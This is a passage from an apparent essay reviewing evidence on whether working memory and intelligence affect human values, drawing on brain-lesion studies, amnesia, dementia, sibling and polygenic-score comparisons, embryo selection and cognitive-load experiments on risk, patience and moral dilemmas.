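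The task also depends heavily on memory. Bagneux, Thomassin and colleagues (2013), in *Working Memory in the Processing of the Iowa Gambling Task*, tested 83 healthy students. Working memory capacity was unrelated to their first 40 choices, but it correlated with good choices over the next 40 (0.48 for the first 20 and 0.37 for the second 20). Over the last 20 choices, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. In some experiments, though not all, healthy players also choose worse when given something else to remember. Patients with amnesia fail to develop a clear preference for the good decks, since someone who can't remember which decks lost her money will choose badly whatever she wants. Yet Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues, in *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, found that a person with amnesia was neither risk-taking nor impulsive.

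### Betting when the odds are visible

In *Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Patients with Posterior Parietal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Injury* (2013), Studer, Manes and colleagues avoided this problem by using a task that required no learning. Participants saw a wheel with ten segments, of which four, six or eight were winning, and bet 10, 50 or 90 points on the spin. With four winning segments, a bet of 90 loses 18 points on average and a bet of 10 loses 2. With eight, the same bets gain 54 and 6 points on average.

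Thirteen patients had ventromedial damage, and 13 had damage to the posterior parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain. The parietal patients bet about as much overall as 22 healthy people, but they adjusted their bets less to the odds, betting too much when the odds were bad and too little when they were good. The ventromedial patients bet more overall, especially on wheels that would probably lose. Healthy participants finished with an average of 1,311 points, compared with 1,123 for the ventromedial group and 1,058 for the parietal group.

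The parietal patients seem to have lost some ability, since they were no keener on risk than anyone else but made worse use of the odds. The ventromedial patients' wants may have changed, and Studer and colleagues note that such patients might genuinely prefer riskier options. The groups did equally well on two tests of reasoning about probability that involved no bets, so the ventromedial patients probably understood the risks they were taking. Alternatively, they might have wanted to avoid losses as much as ever but not felt the danger when they bet.

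The results only partly separate the two groups. The ventromedial patients also adjusted their bets less than healthy people did, though this may be partly because most of them already bet the maximum on the best wheels.

### Moral judgement after ventromedial damage

In a 2007 study, Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In the best-known dilemma of this kind, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man into its path. The patients were more willing than other people to approve of harming one person to save several.

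The effect is fairly specific. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, ventromedial patients usually answer other moral questions, such as whether to cheat on taxes, much as healthy people do. Their answers differ when they have to imagine seriously injuring someone themselves. They also pay less attention to intentions when judging others, so they might be lenient towards a poisoner whose victim survived.

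Weaker emotion probably explains part of this. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people who sweat more when they consider a dilemma are less likely to approve of the harm, and that ventromedial patients don't have this response before they approve of it. But the patients still seem to act on some emotions. *The role of social cognition in decision making* compares their answers with how the same patients played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. The patients were more likely than others to reject unfair offers, giving up real money out of what looked like anger. The dilemmas were hypothetical, and nobody knows what the patients would do in a real one.

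If a man used to think it wrong in itself to kill with his own hands, and after an injury he no longer does, his final values have changed. Patients with ventromedial damage are the best candidate examples of goal change in the lesion literature, and their general intelligence is usually intact. They also bear on the disagreement about where values are in the brain. The ventromedial cortex is part of what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem, so the injury left the steering subsystem in place. Millidge could say that the patients lost learned values stored in the cortex, while Byrnes could say that they lost the connection between their thoughts and their innate reactions.

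Damage to memory can also change people's answers. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) gave similar dilemmas to patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure needed for remembering personal experiences and imagining new ones. These patients were less likely than healthy people to approve of harming one person to save several, and they sweated more while considering it. Perhaps they felt the horror of pushing the man but couldn't picture the five deaths it would prevent. If so, their answers changed because they had less to weigh, and their values may have stayed the same.

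### Amnesia and waiting for a reward

Delay discounting, valuing a reward less the later it arrives, offers a more exact way to compare patients with healthy people. Psychologists often describe it with the formula

V = A / (1 + *k*D),

where A is the amount, D is the delay, V is what the delayed reward is worth now, and *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 0.05 per month, $100 in a year is worth about $63 today. If *k* is 0.2, it is worth about $29.

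One might expect people who can't imagine their own future to be very impatient. K.C., a Canadian man, had a motorcycle accident in 1981 that destroyed much of his hippocampus and damaged other parts of his brain. Afterwards he could not recall any event from his life or imagine a future one. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day, he thought for 15 seconds, then said that he didn't know and that his mind was blank.

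Even so, *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (Kwan, Craver and colleagues, 2011) found that K.C.'s discounting was within the normal range. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) reports his choices about rewards of $100 and $2,000 with delays of up to ten years. Like healthy people, he would wait if the later reward was large enough. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the lowest percentile for living for present pleasure, and some of his highest scores were for concern with the future.

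Kwan, Craver and colleagues, in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, compared six people with amnesia with 20 healthy people and, as with K.C., found no difference. By contrast, people with ventromedial damage discount the future unusually steeply. Rosenbaum, Halilova and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Construal Effects Are Independent of Episodic Future Thought*, say it is unclear whether these patients fail to consider the future or consider it but value it less.

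Researchers disagree about whether amnesia affects choice in a subtler way. Healthy people become more patient if they first imagine an event at the time when the money would arrive. So did most of the patients with amnesia in the study of six, but those in an experiment by Daniela Palombo and her colleagues didn't. Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015) suggest in *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus* that the prompts may explain the difference. Their patients were asked to imagine made-up events, such as spending $54 at a bar in a month. The other team used the patients' real plans, such as a granddaughter's birthday party, and a person can know that a party is coming without being able to picture it. Either way, a vivid imagination makes people choose more patiently without necessarily making them care more about the future.

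How impatience is measured may also matter. Palombo and colleagues point out that rats with hippocampal damage do become more impatient. Rats have to wait through the delays and learn from them, whereas the patients answered questions about imaginary sums of money.

Some patients with weaker memories are also more impatient. *Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting* (Dubois, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers people with Alzheimer's disease, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. According to the summary of its evidence in the editorial *Exploring future thinking processes in intertemporal choice and delay discounting*, steep discounting goes with difficulty imagining the future in all three conditions. But these conditions also disrupt networks that include the ventromedial cortex, which could explain the impatience. The people with amnesia are better evidence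 of what memory loss does by itself.

Amnesia is still an imperfect stand-in for a loss of working memory. K.C. could not remember events from his past or imagine his future, but after his 15-second silence he could still repeat what Tulving had asked him.

K.C.'s similarity to healthy people also doesn't show that his values stayed the same. Before the accident he was a daredevil who worked as a roadie for rock bands and sometimes drank and behaved rashly. Afterwards he was calm, quiet and content. Nobody had measured his discounting when he was young, and he may have been much less patient then. Craver and colleagues note that other people with amnesia have a variety of personalities, so the memory loss may not have caused the change.

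### How relatives see dementia

Relatives can compare patients with how they were before the illness, which is rarely possible in laboratory tests. In 2015 Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked relatives of patients with one of three diseases how much the patient still seemed like the same person. Frontotemporal dementia often affects judgement and social behaviour first, Alzheimer's disease usually starts with memory, and motor neurone disease mainly weakens the muscles. Relatives reported the most change of identity in frontotemporal dementia and the least in motor neurone disease. Changes in moral traits were the main predictor of their answers, while memory loss had no measurable effect of its own.

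This suggests that a person can lose much of her memory without seeming to lose her moral character. It is less informative about other values. If a patient stopped caring about chess or her career, her relatives might not think she had become someone else, but her final values could still have changed.

Tests of the patients themselves suggest something similar. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (Tavakolan Haghighi, Bertasini and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 90% of people with the behavioural form of the disease approved of pushing a man off a bridge to save five people from a trolley, compared with 45% of healthy people and 45% of people with Alzheimer's disease. All three groups gave similar answers when saving the five only required flipping a switch.

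People with frontotemporal dementia still know the rules. In another study in the same review, they rated how wrong various acts were about as well as healthy people did. Yet some patients steal or assault people. If a man says that stealing is wrong and then steals, his relatives would find it hard to tell whether he no longer cares about honesty or lacks self-control, like the smoker who wants to quit.

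These patients don't simply enjoy risk, either. They often choose the bad decks in the gambling task, including some with normal results on standard cognitive tests, although one study found that higher-functioning patients did as well as healthy people. But in a task where each pump of a balloon earns money until it bursts, they stopped pumping sooner than healthy people and took what they had. A preference for money now over more money later would explain both results. It could come from caring less about the future or from being worse at thinking about it.

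### From losing memory to gaining it

Most of these studies are very small. The double dissociation reported in 1998 is based on four patients with ventromedial damage and about as many with right dorsolateral damage. If memory loss changed discounting in 30% of patients, a study of six would still have about a 12% chance (0.7<sup>6</sup>) of including no one whose discounting had changed.

Strokes and tumours also cause damage that crosses anatomical boundaries. K.C.'s injuries extended well beyond his hippocampus, so we can't be sure which of them made him calmer. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using magnetic stimulation to briefly disrupt a chosen area in healthy people.

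Even larger and cleaner studies of brain damage would show the effects of losing capacity, not of gaining it. In the earlier example with five consequences, someone who can hold three in mind chooses option A. She still chooses A if an injury reduces that number to one, but switches to B if an implant raises it to four. A researcher who studied only the injury would conclude that memory makes no difference to her choices.

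The same could be true of values. An injury can remove an ability but not what a person learned by using it. K.C. was about 30 when he had his accident, and had formed most of his attitudes with a healthy brain. A larger working memory, by contrast, could lead someone to learn new values, like the patient who came to love fugues.

Yudkowsky's 2009 point about robustness applies here too. Everyone has been a small child and gets tired, so people are used to having less working memory than usual, but no one is used to having much more.

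Even if brain damage can impair working memory and valuation separately, enhancing one might still change the other. Two lamps on the same circuit pass the test for a double dissociation, because either bulb can burn out while the other stays lit. But raising the voltage to make one brighter also brightens the other, and may blow it. Working memory and valuation could be related in this way if, for instance, both depend on the same supply of dopamine.

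Studies of patients with brain damage can help researchers decide where to put an implant. Damage to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex can weaken working memory while leaving decisions nearly normal, whereas damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex often affects how people handle money, risk and harm to others. An implant that acted only on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex therefore seems less likely to change a person's values directly, although the person might still acquire new values while using it.

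## Differences between people and between siblings

People differ a good deal in intelligence even without surgery or injury. If intelligence affects values, more intelligent people should on average want different things from less intelligent people. Most of the studies measured general intelligence rather than working memory, but people who do well on tests of one usually do well on tests of the other.

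### Patience, risk and generosity

The link with patience is the best documented. The review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* reports that Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray pooled 24 studies and found a correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and delay discounting, so more intelligent people were somewhat more willing to wait. At that correlation, the more intelligent of two random people will be the more patient one about 57% of the time. The link didn't depend on the kind of intelligence test or discounting task, but it was weaker when participants had only a chance of receiving the money they chose.

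In *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) studied about 1,000 German adults in their homes. The participants took two 90-second tests, matching symbols to digits and naming animals. With real money at stake, 500 participants chose between money now and money in a year, and 452 others made choices involving lotteries. People with higher test scores were more patient and more willing to take risks, even after the researchers allowed for education, income and shortage of cash.

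One explanation Dohmen and colleagues consider is that some people treat each choice as if it stood alone. A woman who thinks only about the chance of losing €100 may refuse a favourable bet. With the same values, she might accept it if she kept in mind that €100 is a tiny part of what she will earn in her life.

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, tested 1,066 trainee truck drivers in the United States. Drivers with higher IQs were more patient, and the link was about as strong for choices between payments on two future dates as for choices that included a payment today. Better impulse control would mainly help people resist money they could have today, so it probably doesn't explain the whole link.

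The drivers with higher IQs seem to have followed the average payoffs more closely than the others did. They were more likely to take a favourable gamble that could only win them money, and more likely to accept a small certain loss to avoid a gamble with a larger expected loss. Someone who simply enjoyed risk would have gambled in both cases.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Lau Lilleholt found a similar pattern. Across 97 studies of gambles in which people could only win, more intelligent people were slightly less averse to risk. Lilleholt found no link in gambles in which people could only lose, or in gambles in which they could either win or lose. If intelligence changed how much people liked risk in general, the link should have appeared in all three kinds of gamble.

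Burks and colleagues also had the drivers play a trust game. One player could send another $5, and the other could send back up to $5. The researchers doubled any money sent in either direction. Drivers with higher IQs were more likely to send the first $5. They also returned more to people who had trusted them and less to people who had sent nothing, so they were more selective but not necessarily more generous. They were readier to send the first $5 partly because they judged the other players more accurately. Drivers underestimated how trusting the others would be, but those with higher IQs underestimated it less. After the researchers accounted for expected repayments and attitudes to risk, IQ was only weakly linked to sending money.

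The Global Preference Survey, which Armin Falk and colleagues published in 2018, covered about 80,000 people in 76 countries. People who rated their own maths ability higher also scored higher on patience, willingness to take risks and altruism. However, the survey didn't measure intelligence, and people who overrate their maths ability may also overrate their generosity.

### When random errors look like caution

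Researchers often measure attitudes to risk with a list of choices between a safe lottery and a risky one. The risky lottery pays more with each row, so most people choose the safe one at first and then switch. The later they switch, the more averse to risk they seem.

Suppose a list has ten rows, and 20% of the time a woman makes an error and switches at a row picked at random. The average of the rows from 1 to 10 is 5.5, so if her true switching row is *T*, the average row on record is

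0.8 × *T* + 0.2 × 5.5.

If she would really switch at row 3, her recorded switch averages row 3.5, which makes her seem more risk-averse than she is. On another list, with different payoffs, she might really switch at row 8 but be recorded at 7.5, and so seem less risk-averse than she is.

| True switching row | Average record with 20% errors | Average record with 10% errors | What halving her errors seems to do |
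|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.25 | Makes her bolder |
| 8 | 7.5 | 7.75 | Makes her more cautious |

A drug that halved her errors would therefore seem to make her bolder on one list and more cautious on the other. If the drug really made her bolder, she would tend to switch earlier on both.

Andersson, Holm and colleagues showed in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability* that this can happen with real people. They gave a random sample of Danish adults 20 visual puzzles and a list on which people who didn't mind risk would switch at row 3. A year later, many of the same adults completed another list, on which people who didn't mind risk would switch at row 6. Most people are mildly averse to risk. An error-free person with the average risk aversion that the researchers estimated would switch at row 4 of the first list, before the middle, and at row 7 of the second, after the middle.

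People who solved more puzzles made fewer safe choices on the earlier list (a correlation of −0.073) and more on the later list (0.114). Among the 905 people whose answers to both lists were usable, the correlations were −0.120 and 0.084. Intelligence can't make the same people both more and less averse to risk, so Andersson and colleagues concluded that the correlations came from noise in people's choices.

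They then combined the two lists in a statistical model. When they assumed that everyone was equally prone to error, more intelligent people seemed slightly less averse to risk. When they let error rates vary with intelligence, that link was no longer statistically significant, and more intelligent people made clearly fewer errors. The model could still detect differences in preference, because people who scored higher for agreeableness or openness were more averse to risk whether or not error rates could vary.

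Random errors in people's choices could explain several of the earlier results. Burks and colleagues found that drivers in the top quarter for IQ were about 25% more likely than those in the bottom quarter to make consistent choices about risk. Andersson and colleagues point out that errors would have exaggerated risk aversion on two of the drivers' lists of choices and understated it on a third, the one involving losses. Drivers with higher IQs took more risks on the first two lists and fewer on the third, as we would expect if they made fewer errors, although people may also think differently about losses.

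Errors can look like selfishness or spite in the same way. The paper *Angels and Demons* describes an experiment by Corgnet and colleagues in which students who scored higher on a test of reflection were less likely to behave spitefully and less likely to insist on equal shares. Suppose 5% of people prefer a spiteful option to a kind one, and people choose between the two at random 20% of the time. They will then choose the spiteful option 14% of the time (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%). If more careful people never chose at random, they would seem much less spiteful, even if the same share of them preferred the spiteful option.

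The link between intelligence and patience is harder to dismiss. Errors can bias results from lists of payments at different dates, as they can with lists of gambles, but Shamosh and Gray found the link across different measures, and errors would have to bias most of them in the same direction to produce it. Later experiments can check for errors more directly, for instance with riskless versions of gambles.

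### Money, misfortune and family background

Even a real difference in choices may come from people's circumstances. Suppose a man owes money on a credit card that charges 40% a year. If he takes €100 now, he can pay off debt that would grow to €140 in a year, so he is right to choose that over €130 a year from now. Someone with the same values but some savings would be right to wait. If people with lower test scores are more often in debt, they will seem less patient as a group.

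Circumstances can also affect both test scores and preferences. *Negative shocks predict change in cognitive function and preferences* reports a survey that followed about 4,900 people in Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom during the COVID-19 pandemic. People who had experienced a setback in work or health, or another stressful event, did worse on a short reasoning test and were more willing to take risks and to punish others. A researcher who compared only test scores and preferences could have concluded that poor reasoning makes people more willing to punish others.

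Statistical controls can remove some of this. In *Association of cognition with temporal discounting in community based older persons*, older people with better cognition discounted the future less, even when the researchers controlled for age, education, income and chronic illness. But researchers can only control for what they have measured. For example, parents who talk through decisions with their children might improve both the children's reasoning and their patience, and few surveys record whether parents do this.

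Siblings offer a better comparison because they usually share their parents, home and neighbourhood. If the more intelligent of two sisters is also the more patient, their family's level of education can't explain the difference.

### Polygenic scores and the genetic lottery

A polygenic score estimates a trait from a person's DNA. Researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people to find which genetic variants are more common among those with, say, higher test scores. Everyone has zero, one or two copies of each variant. If β is a variant's estimated effect and *x* is the number of copies a person has, her score is

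β<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> + …

and so on for all the variants.

Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, followed 10,000 white British children from infancy to early adulthood. The polygenic score accounted for almost none of the differences in the children's cognitive ability in infancy, but for 12% by early adulthood, a correlation of about 0.35.

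Some of that predictive power comes from the home. Parents with many of these variants tend to have more education and money, and they pass on both the variants and the advantages, so a child with a high score may do well partly because of the home she grew up in.

Comparing siblings avoids this problem because chance determines which of their parents' variants each one inherits. If each parent has one copy of a variant, each child has a 25% chance of inheriting no copies, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* calls this a lottery and contrasts it with the lasting advantages that every child in a household shares.

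Polygenic scores for cognitive ability usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between unrelated people. In *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction*, estimates for IQ and school achievement were about 60% smaller within families than between them, probably mainly because of the families' social position. *Family income and polygenic scores are independently but not interactively associated with cognitive performance*, a study of 5,549 children, also found that the scores mostly reflected differences between families. In contrast, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) used a new score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings and found mostly direct genetic effects.

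Comparing siblings doesn't remove every difficulty. Veller et al. (2024) argue in *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects* that the results can be hard to interpret when a genetic variant has different effects in different families, though they expect smaller biases than in studies of unrelated people. Siblings also have different friends and teachers. And if the more intelligent of two sisters stays in school longer, whatever she learns there will count as an effect of her intelligence.

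### Intelligence and political beliefs

*Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) used siblings to study political beliefs, which are closer to values. The data covered more than 300 families in Minnesota, many with adopted children. The children took IQ tests at about age 15 and answered questions about politics at about 32.

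In the whole sample, people whose IQ was one standard deviation higher (about 15 points) were 0.35 standard deviations further left on a combined political scale. Between siblings, the difference was 0.26. The more intelligent sibling tended to be less authoritarian (by 0.35) and more socially liberal (by 0.28). Family background therefore explains at most part of the link. Edwards and colleagues also cite a study of about 700 Swedish siblings in which the link was about as strong between siblings as between unrelated people.

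They then divided the effect of a person's polygenic score on her politics by its effect on her IQ. This ratio equals the effect of IQ on politics if the genes affect politics only through intelligence. After they controlled for the parents' scores, the ratio was 0.54, about twice the difference they had found between siblings.

That figure is probably too high. Its standard error was 0.19, so any estimate below about 0.37 would not have been statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.3, the study could have detected it only by overestimating its size. The assumption about the genes may also be wrong, because some of the same variants might make people more open to new experiences, and more liberal as a result, without making them more intelligent.

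It is also unclear how far these political beliefs express final values. One statement on the authoritarianism scale was that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues for children to learn. A mother might agree because she values obedience for its own sake, or because she thinks obedient children grow up happier.

Edwards and colleagues mention a possible explanation for working memory in particular, which is that traditional rules and stereotypes save mental effort. A man who finds it hard to weigh the details of each case may prefer a firm rule, such as always punishing theft. With a larger working memory, he could consider why someone stole, and might become more lenient without his values changing.

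The link with economic views suggests that politics also matters. An earlier meta-analysis found that more intelligent people were very slightly more conservative about economics (a correlation of 0.07), but in Minnesota they were more left-wing. Edwards and colleagues speculate that educated people moved towards left-wing parties for social reasons during the 2010s, and then adopted those parties' economic views. They give an older example of people following their party: 37% of Republican activists supported price controls before President Nixon introduced them, and 82% did afterwards. If party loyalty explains part of the link, more intelligent people could lean the other way in another country or decade.

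### Schooling and social position

More intelligent people tend to stay in education longer, earn more and mix with other educated people. Any of these could change what they value. When Edwards and colleagues adjusted for education and income, the political difference between siblings fell only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23, but the estimate based on genes fell from 0.54 to 0.38. The effect of a polygenic score for years of education also fell, from 0.19 to 0.12, after the same adjustment. These estimates are imprecise, and schooling and income could plausibly account for anywhere from a small to a large part of the effect.

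If intelligence affects values mostly through schooling, augmenting an adult's intelligence would change her values less than the sibling studies suggest. Suppose an intelligent girl goes to university, makes friends from other countries and comes to care about strangers abroad. Her intelligence contributed to this change only by getting her into university. A woman of 50 who received a memory implant would probably keep her job, her friends and her town. A child who was more intelligent from birth would be exposed to all the influences that come with schooling.

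Dohmen and colleagues' results are a partial exception, since people with higher test scores were more patient even than others with similar education and income. But that doesn't rule out effects of childhood or family background, and their study didn't compare siblings.

### Genes that affect both intelligence and other traits

A genetic correlation measures the extent to which two traits are associated with the same genetic differences. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the genes associated with one trait don't predict the other. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues analysed about 270,000 people and found that intelligence had genetic correlations of about −0.2 with schizophrenia, between −0.3 and −0.4 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and about 0.25 with autism. Intelligence is also genetically correlated with personality traits such as openness.

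These correlations don't show that intelligence genes directly produce the other traits. A gene might improve someone's memory, and the better memory might then make her more interested in new ideas. Or intelligent people might tend to have children with liberal people. Their children would inherit variants linked to both traits, so the traits would become genetically correlated even if no single gene affected both.

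The overlaps are also weak. In *Effect of polygenic scores on the relationship between psychosis and cognition*, adults with higher polygenic scores for schizophrenia did slightly worse on a block-arranging test, but not on the other cognitive tests. Scores for bipolar disorder had no clear link with any of the tests.

People's jobs are a rough guide to their interests. *Neuropsychiatric polygenic scores are weak predictors of professional categories* (Voloudakis, Therrien and colleagues, 2025) compared 421,889 people's genetic scores for 17 psychiatric and neurological traits with the kind of work they did. In the strongest link, each standard deviation increase in a score was associated with 1.1 times the odds of doing a particular type of work. If 10% of people with an average score did that type of work, about 10.9% of those one standard deviation higher would do it. Genes that affect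 psychiatric traits evidently have little effect on which careers people enter.

### Choosing between embryos

In embryo selection, parents who use in vitro fertilisation choose an embryo partly for its polygenic score. The likely gain from one round is small. The best of five embryos should score about 1.16 standard deviations above the average of the five, where the standard deviation among siblings is about 0.71 times that of the population. If the score has a correlation of 0.35 with intelligence and works equally well within families, the expected gain is

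1.16 × 0.71 × 0.35 × 15 ≈ 4 IQ points.

If half of the score's predictive power comes from family background, the gain is only about 2 points.

Any shift in values would probably be small too. Four IQ points is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. If a full standard deviation moves a person's politics 0.26 standard deviations to the left, as it did between siblings in Minnesota, the chosen child would on average be about 0.07 standard deviations further left than an unselected sibling, which is too small a difference for her parents to notice.

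Weak correlations are reassuring only about small increases in intelligence. TsviBT hopes for people seven standard deviations above average. At the same rate, their politics would be 1.8 standard deviations to the left of average, further left than about 96% of the population. Nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear that far, since the sibling studies included no one nearly that intelligent.

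Selecting for intelligence could also change other traits through genetic correlations. Based on the 2018 figures, strong selection would tend to lower the risk of schizophrenia and raise the chance of autism. Parents could counteract such changes by considering several polygenic scores at once, though this would reduce the gain in intelligence. They could not do this for traits that researchers can't yet predict well from DNA, probably including kindness. *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises the worry that increasing only the traits that are easy to measure could distort people in some way.

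Choosing an embryo doesn't change anyone's values, because the parents are choosing among possible children who don't have any yet. The selected children might still value different things from the siblings who could have been born instead, and whether they do is what matters to the people who will live with them.

Enhanced children's upbringing might matter more than their genes. According to *HIA and X-risk part 2*, parents who choose enhancement may be unusually confident in technology or inclined to recruit their children to a cause, and children persecuted for being enhanced might become selfish or reckless. Researchers could partly test for this by comparing selected children with unselected siblings from the same home. This would control for having ambitious parents, but not for the effect of knowing that one was chosen for intelligence.

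## Experiments that shrink or enlarge working memory

The more intelligent of two sisters usually also has different friends, teachers and genes, so it's hard to say how her intelligence affected her values. An experimenter can avoid this problem by picking people at random, changing their working memory and comparing their choices with everyone else's. Shrinking working memory takes a few seconds, but enlarging it takes weeks of training and the gains are modest.

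### Choosing while remembering digits

Researchers shrink the working memory available to someone by filling it with other information. A participant looks at a string of digits, makes a decision while trying to remember them, and then types them in. Psychologists call this burden cognitive load.

Deck and Jahedi (2015), in *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Economic Decision Making*, used the method to study several kinds of decision in the same people. Ball, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making*, repeated one of Deck and Jahedi's two experiments with 198 participants at Virginia Tech, using the original software and registering their predictions beforehand. Each participant did 80 short tasks, half while remembering one digit and half while remembering eight. The digits appeared for three seconds. Participants then had up to ten seconds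 for a task such as solving an arithmetic problem, choosing between a sure payment and a gamble, or choosing between $100 soon and a larger sum later. They could earn $22 for remembering the digits and $12 for a correct sum, so they had a reason to put the digits first.

| Change with eight digits instead of one, in percentage points | Original experiment (Arkansas) | Repeat (Virginia Tech) |
|---|---|---|
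| Solving the arithmetic problem | −12.2 | −6.9 |
| Choosing the gamble | −5.4 | −0.5 |
| Choosing the earlier payment | −4.1 | −0.7 |

In Arkansas, cognitive load made people more cautious and slightly more patient, though the choices about patience involved imaginary money. But Deck and Jahedi concluded from their other experiment that load makes people less patient about money. They found no such effect for consumer goods, and load didn't lead people to choose unhealthier snacks.

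At Virginia Tech, load had a clear effect only on arithmetic. The estimate for gambles has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so load probably changed these students' attitude to risk less than it had seemed to in Arkansas. Ball and colleagues also tested each student's memory separately, and load had no clear effect on risk-taking in either the half with better memories or the half with worse ones.

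These choices may have been too easy to reveal much. Choosing between a sure $10 and an even chance of $22 involves only three or four numbers, which might fit in the memory the digits left free. Participants also recalled the eight digits correctly only 36% of the time, so some may have given up on the digits and concentrated on the choice.

### How load can imitate a new preference

In these experiments, the sure payment was always on the left of the screen and the gamble on the right, and in choices between an earlier and a later payment, the earlier one was on the left. Suppose a woman would normally take the gamble 60% of the time and the earlier payment 30% of the time. If load makes her pick the left-hand option without thinking in one choice out of ten, she will take the gamble 54% of the time (0.9 × 60%) and the earlier payment 37% of the time (0.9 × 30% + 10%). She will seem more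 cautious and less patient, although she values money, safety and the future as before.

Load can also make choices more random. Ball and colleagues presented half of the gambles as gains and half as losses. In one gain version, a participant started with $2 and chose between gaining $10 for certain and an even chance of gaining $22 or nothing. In the matching loss version, she started with $24 and chose between losing $12 for certain and an even chance of losing $22 or nothing. In both versions, she would end up with either $12 for certain or an even chance of $2 or $24.

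With one digit to remember, people took the gamble 61% of the time in the gain version and 45% of the time in the loss version. With eight digits, the figures were 57% and 48%, so the wording affected choices much more than the load did. Under the heavier load, both rates were closer to 50%, as they would be if people chose at random more often. The evidence for this is weak, because neither shift was statistically significant when Ball and colleagues compared each person's choices under the two loads. They suggest that load might instead strengthen a common tendency to be cautious about gains and daring about losses.

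The load lasts only a few seconds, which is another reason to suspect that it causes errors rather than changing values. If a woman refuses a gamble while remembering eight digits and accepts the same gamble a minute later, she more likely got distracted than stopped valuing money and then started again. This isn't conclusive, since a few drinks can change what someone wants for an evening. But the same load also made people worse at multiplication, where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's values.

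### Generosity, honesty and moral dilemmas

Money gambles reveal little about how people treat one another. Judd Kessler and Stephan Meier found that cognitive load affected how much people gave to charity, but they didn't get the same result when they repeated the experiment. They thought the order of the tasks might explain the difference. Hurrying people is another way to limit their thinking. In 2017, researchers at 21 laboratories repeated an experiment in which people under time pressure had contributed more to a shared fund, and found that hurried and unhurried groups gave almost identical amounts.

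*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* combines 73 comparisons, with 12,711 participants, of how often people lied when they relied on intuition and when they had more chance to think. Intuition led more people to lie when the victim was abstract, such as a research budget, but had no significant effect when the victim was a particular person. For abstract victims, the effect was large enough to raise the share of liars from 40% to about 49%. Perhaps people notice harm to a particular person without effort, but have to stop and think about who loses when a budget does. The liars might then care about both kinds of victim but fail to think of the abstract one in time.

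The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that in moral dilemmas, gut reactions favour rules, such as the rule against killing, while reflection favours saving the greatest number. If he is right, people under cognitive load should be less willing to push one man in front of a trolley to save five, and people with larger working memories might be more willing.

A 2024 meta-analysis combined 68 studies, with 14,003 participants in total, that used cognitive load, time pressure, fatigue or instructions to change how carefully people thought. The more reflective groups were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several by 0.06 standard deviations, which fell just short of statistical significance. At that size, a random person from the more reflective group would be more willing than a random person from the other group about 52% of the time. The effect disappeared after a correction for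 unpublished negative results.

*Intuitive deontology?* (2025), a larger meta-analysis of 139 studies, found a small but statistically significant effect. If half of people approved of the sacrifice after reflecting, about 46% would approve when relying on intuition. This difference is far smaller than the effect of frontotemporal dementia, which doubled the share of people who approved of pushing the man.

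People under load also seem to notice when a rule conflicts with the greater good. In the three experiments of *Dual processes and moral conflict*, people were less confident about dilemmas with this conflict, and load didn't reduce the effect. But people who can still judge that something is wrong while remembering something else may have more trouble saying why. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, a preregistered study of 1,686 people, found that load made them less likely to give reasons for their moral judgements.

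Thinking more doesn't always lead people to favour the greater good. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes research in which people who thought about their reasons paid more attention to moral rules, but no more to consequences. A larger working memory might therefore make a person who values both rules and consequences more consistent without moving her towards either.

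### Gambles with the risk taken out

If people misjudge what a gamble is worth, researchers may mistake the error for a taste for risk. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested this by asking people to value sets of 100 imaginary boxes.

In one set of 100 boxes, ten held $25 each and the rest were empty. In the lottery version, a computer would open one box at random and pay whatever was in it, which gives a 10% chance of $25. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the computer would open every box and pay the total divided by 100, which is $2.50 with no risk.

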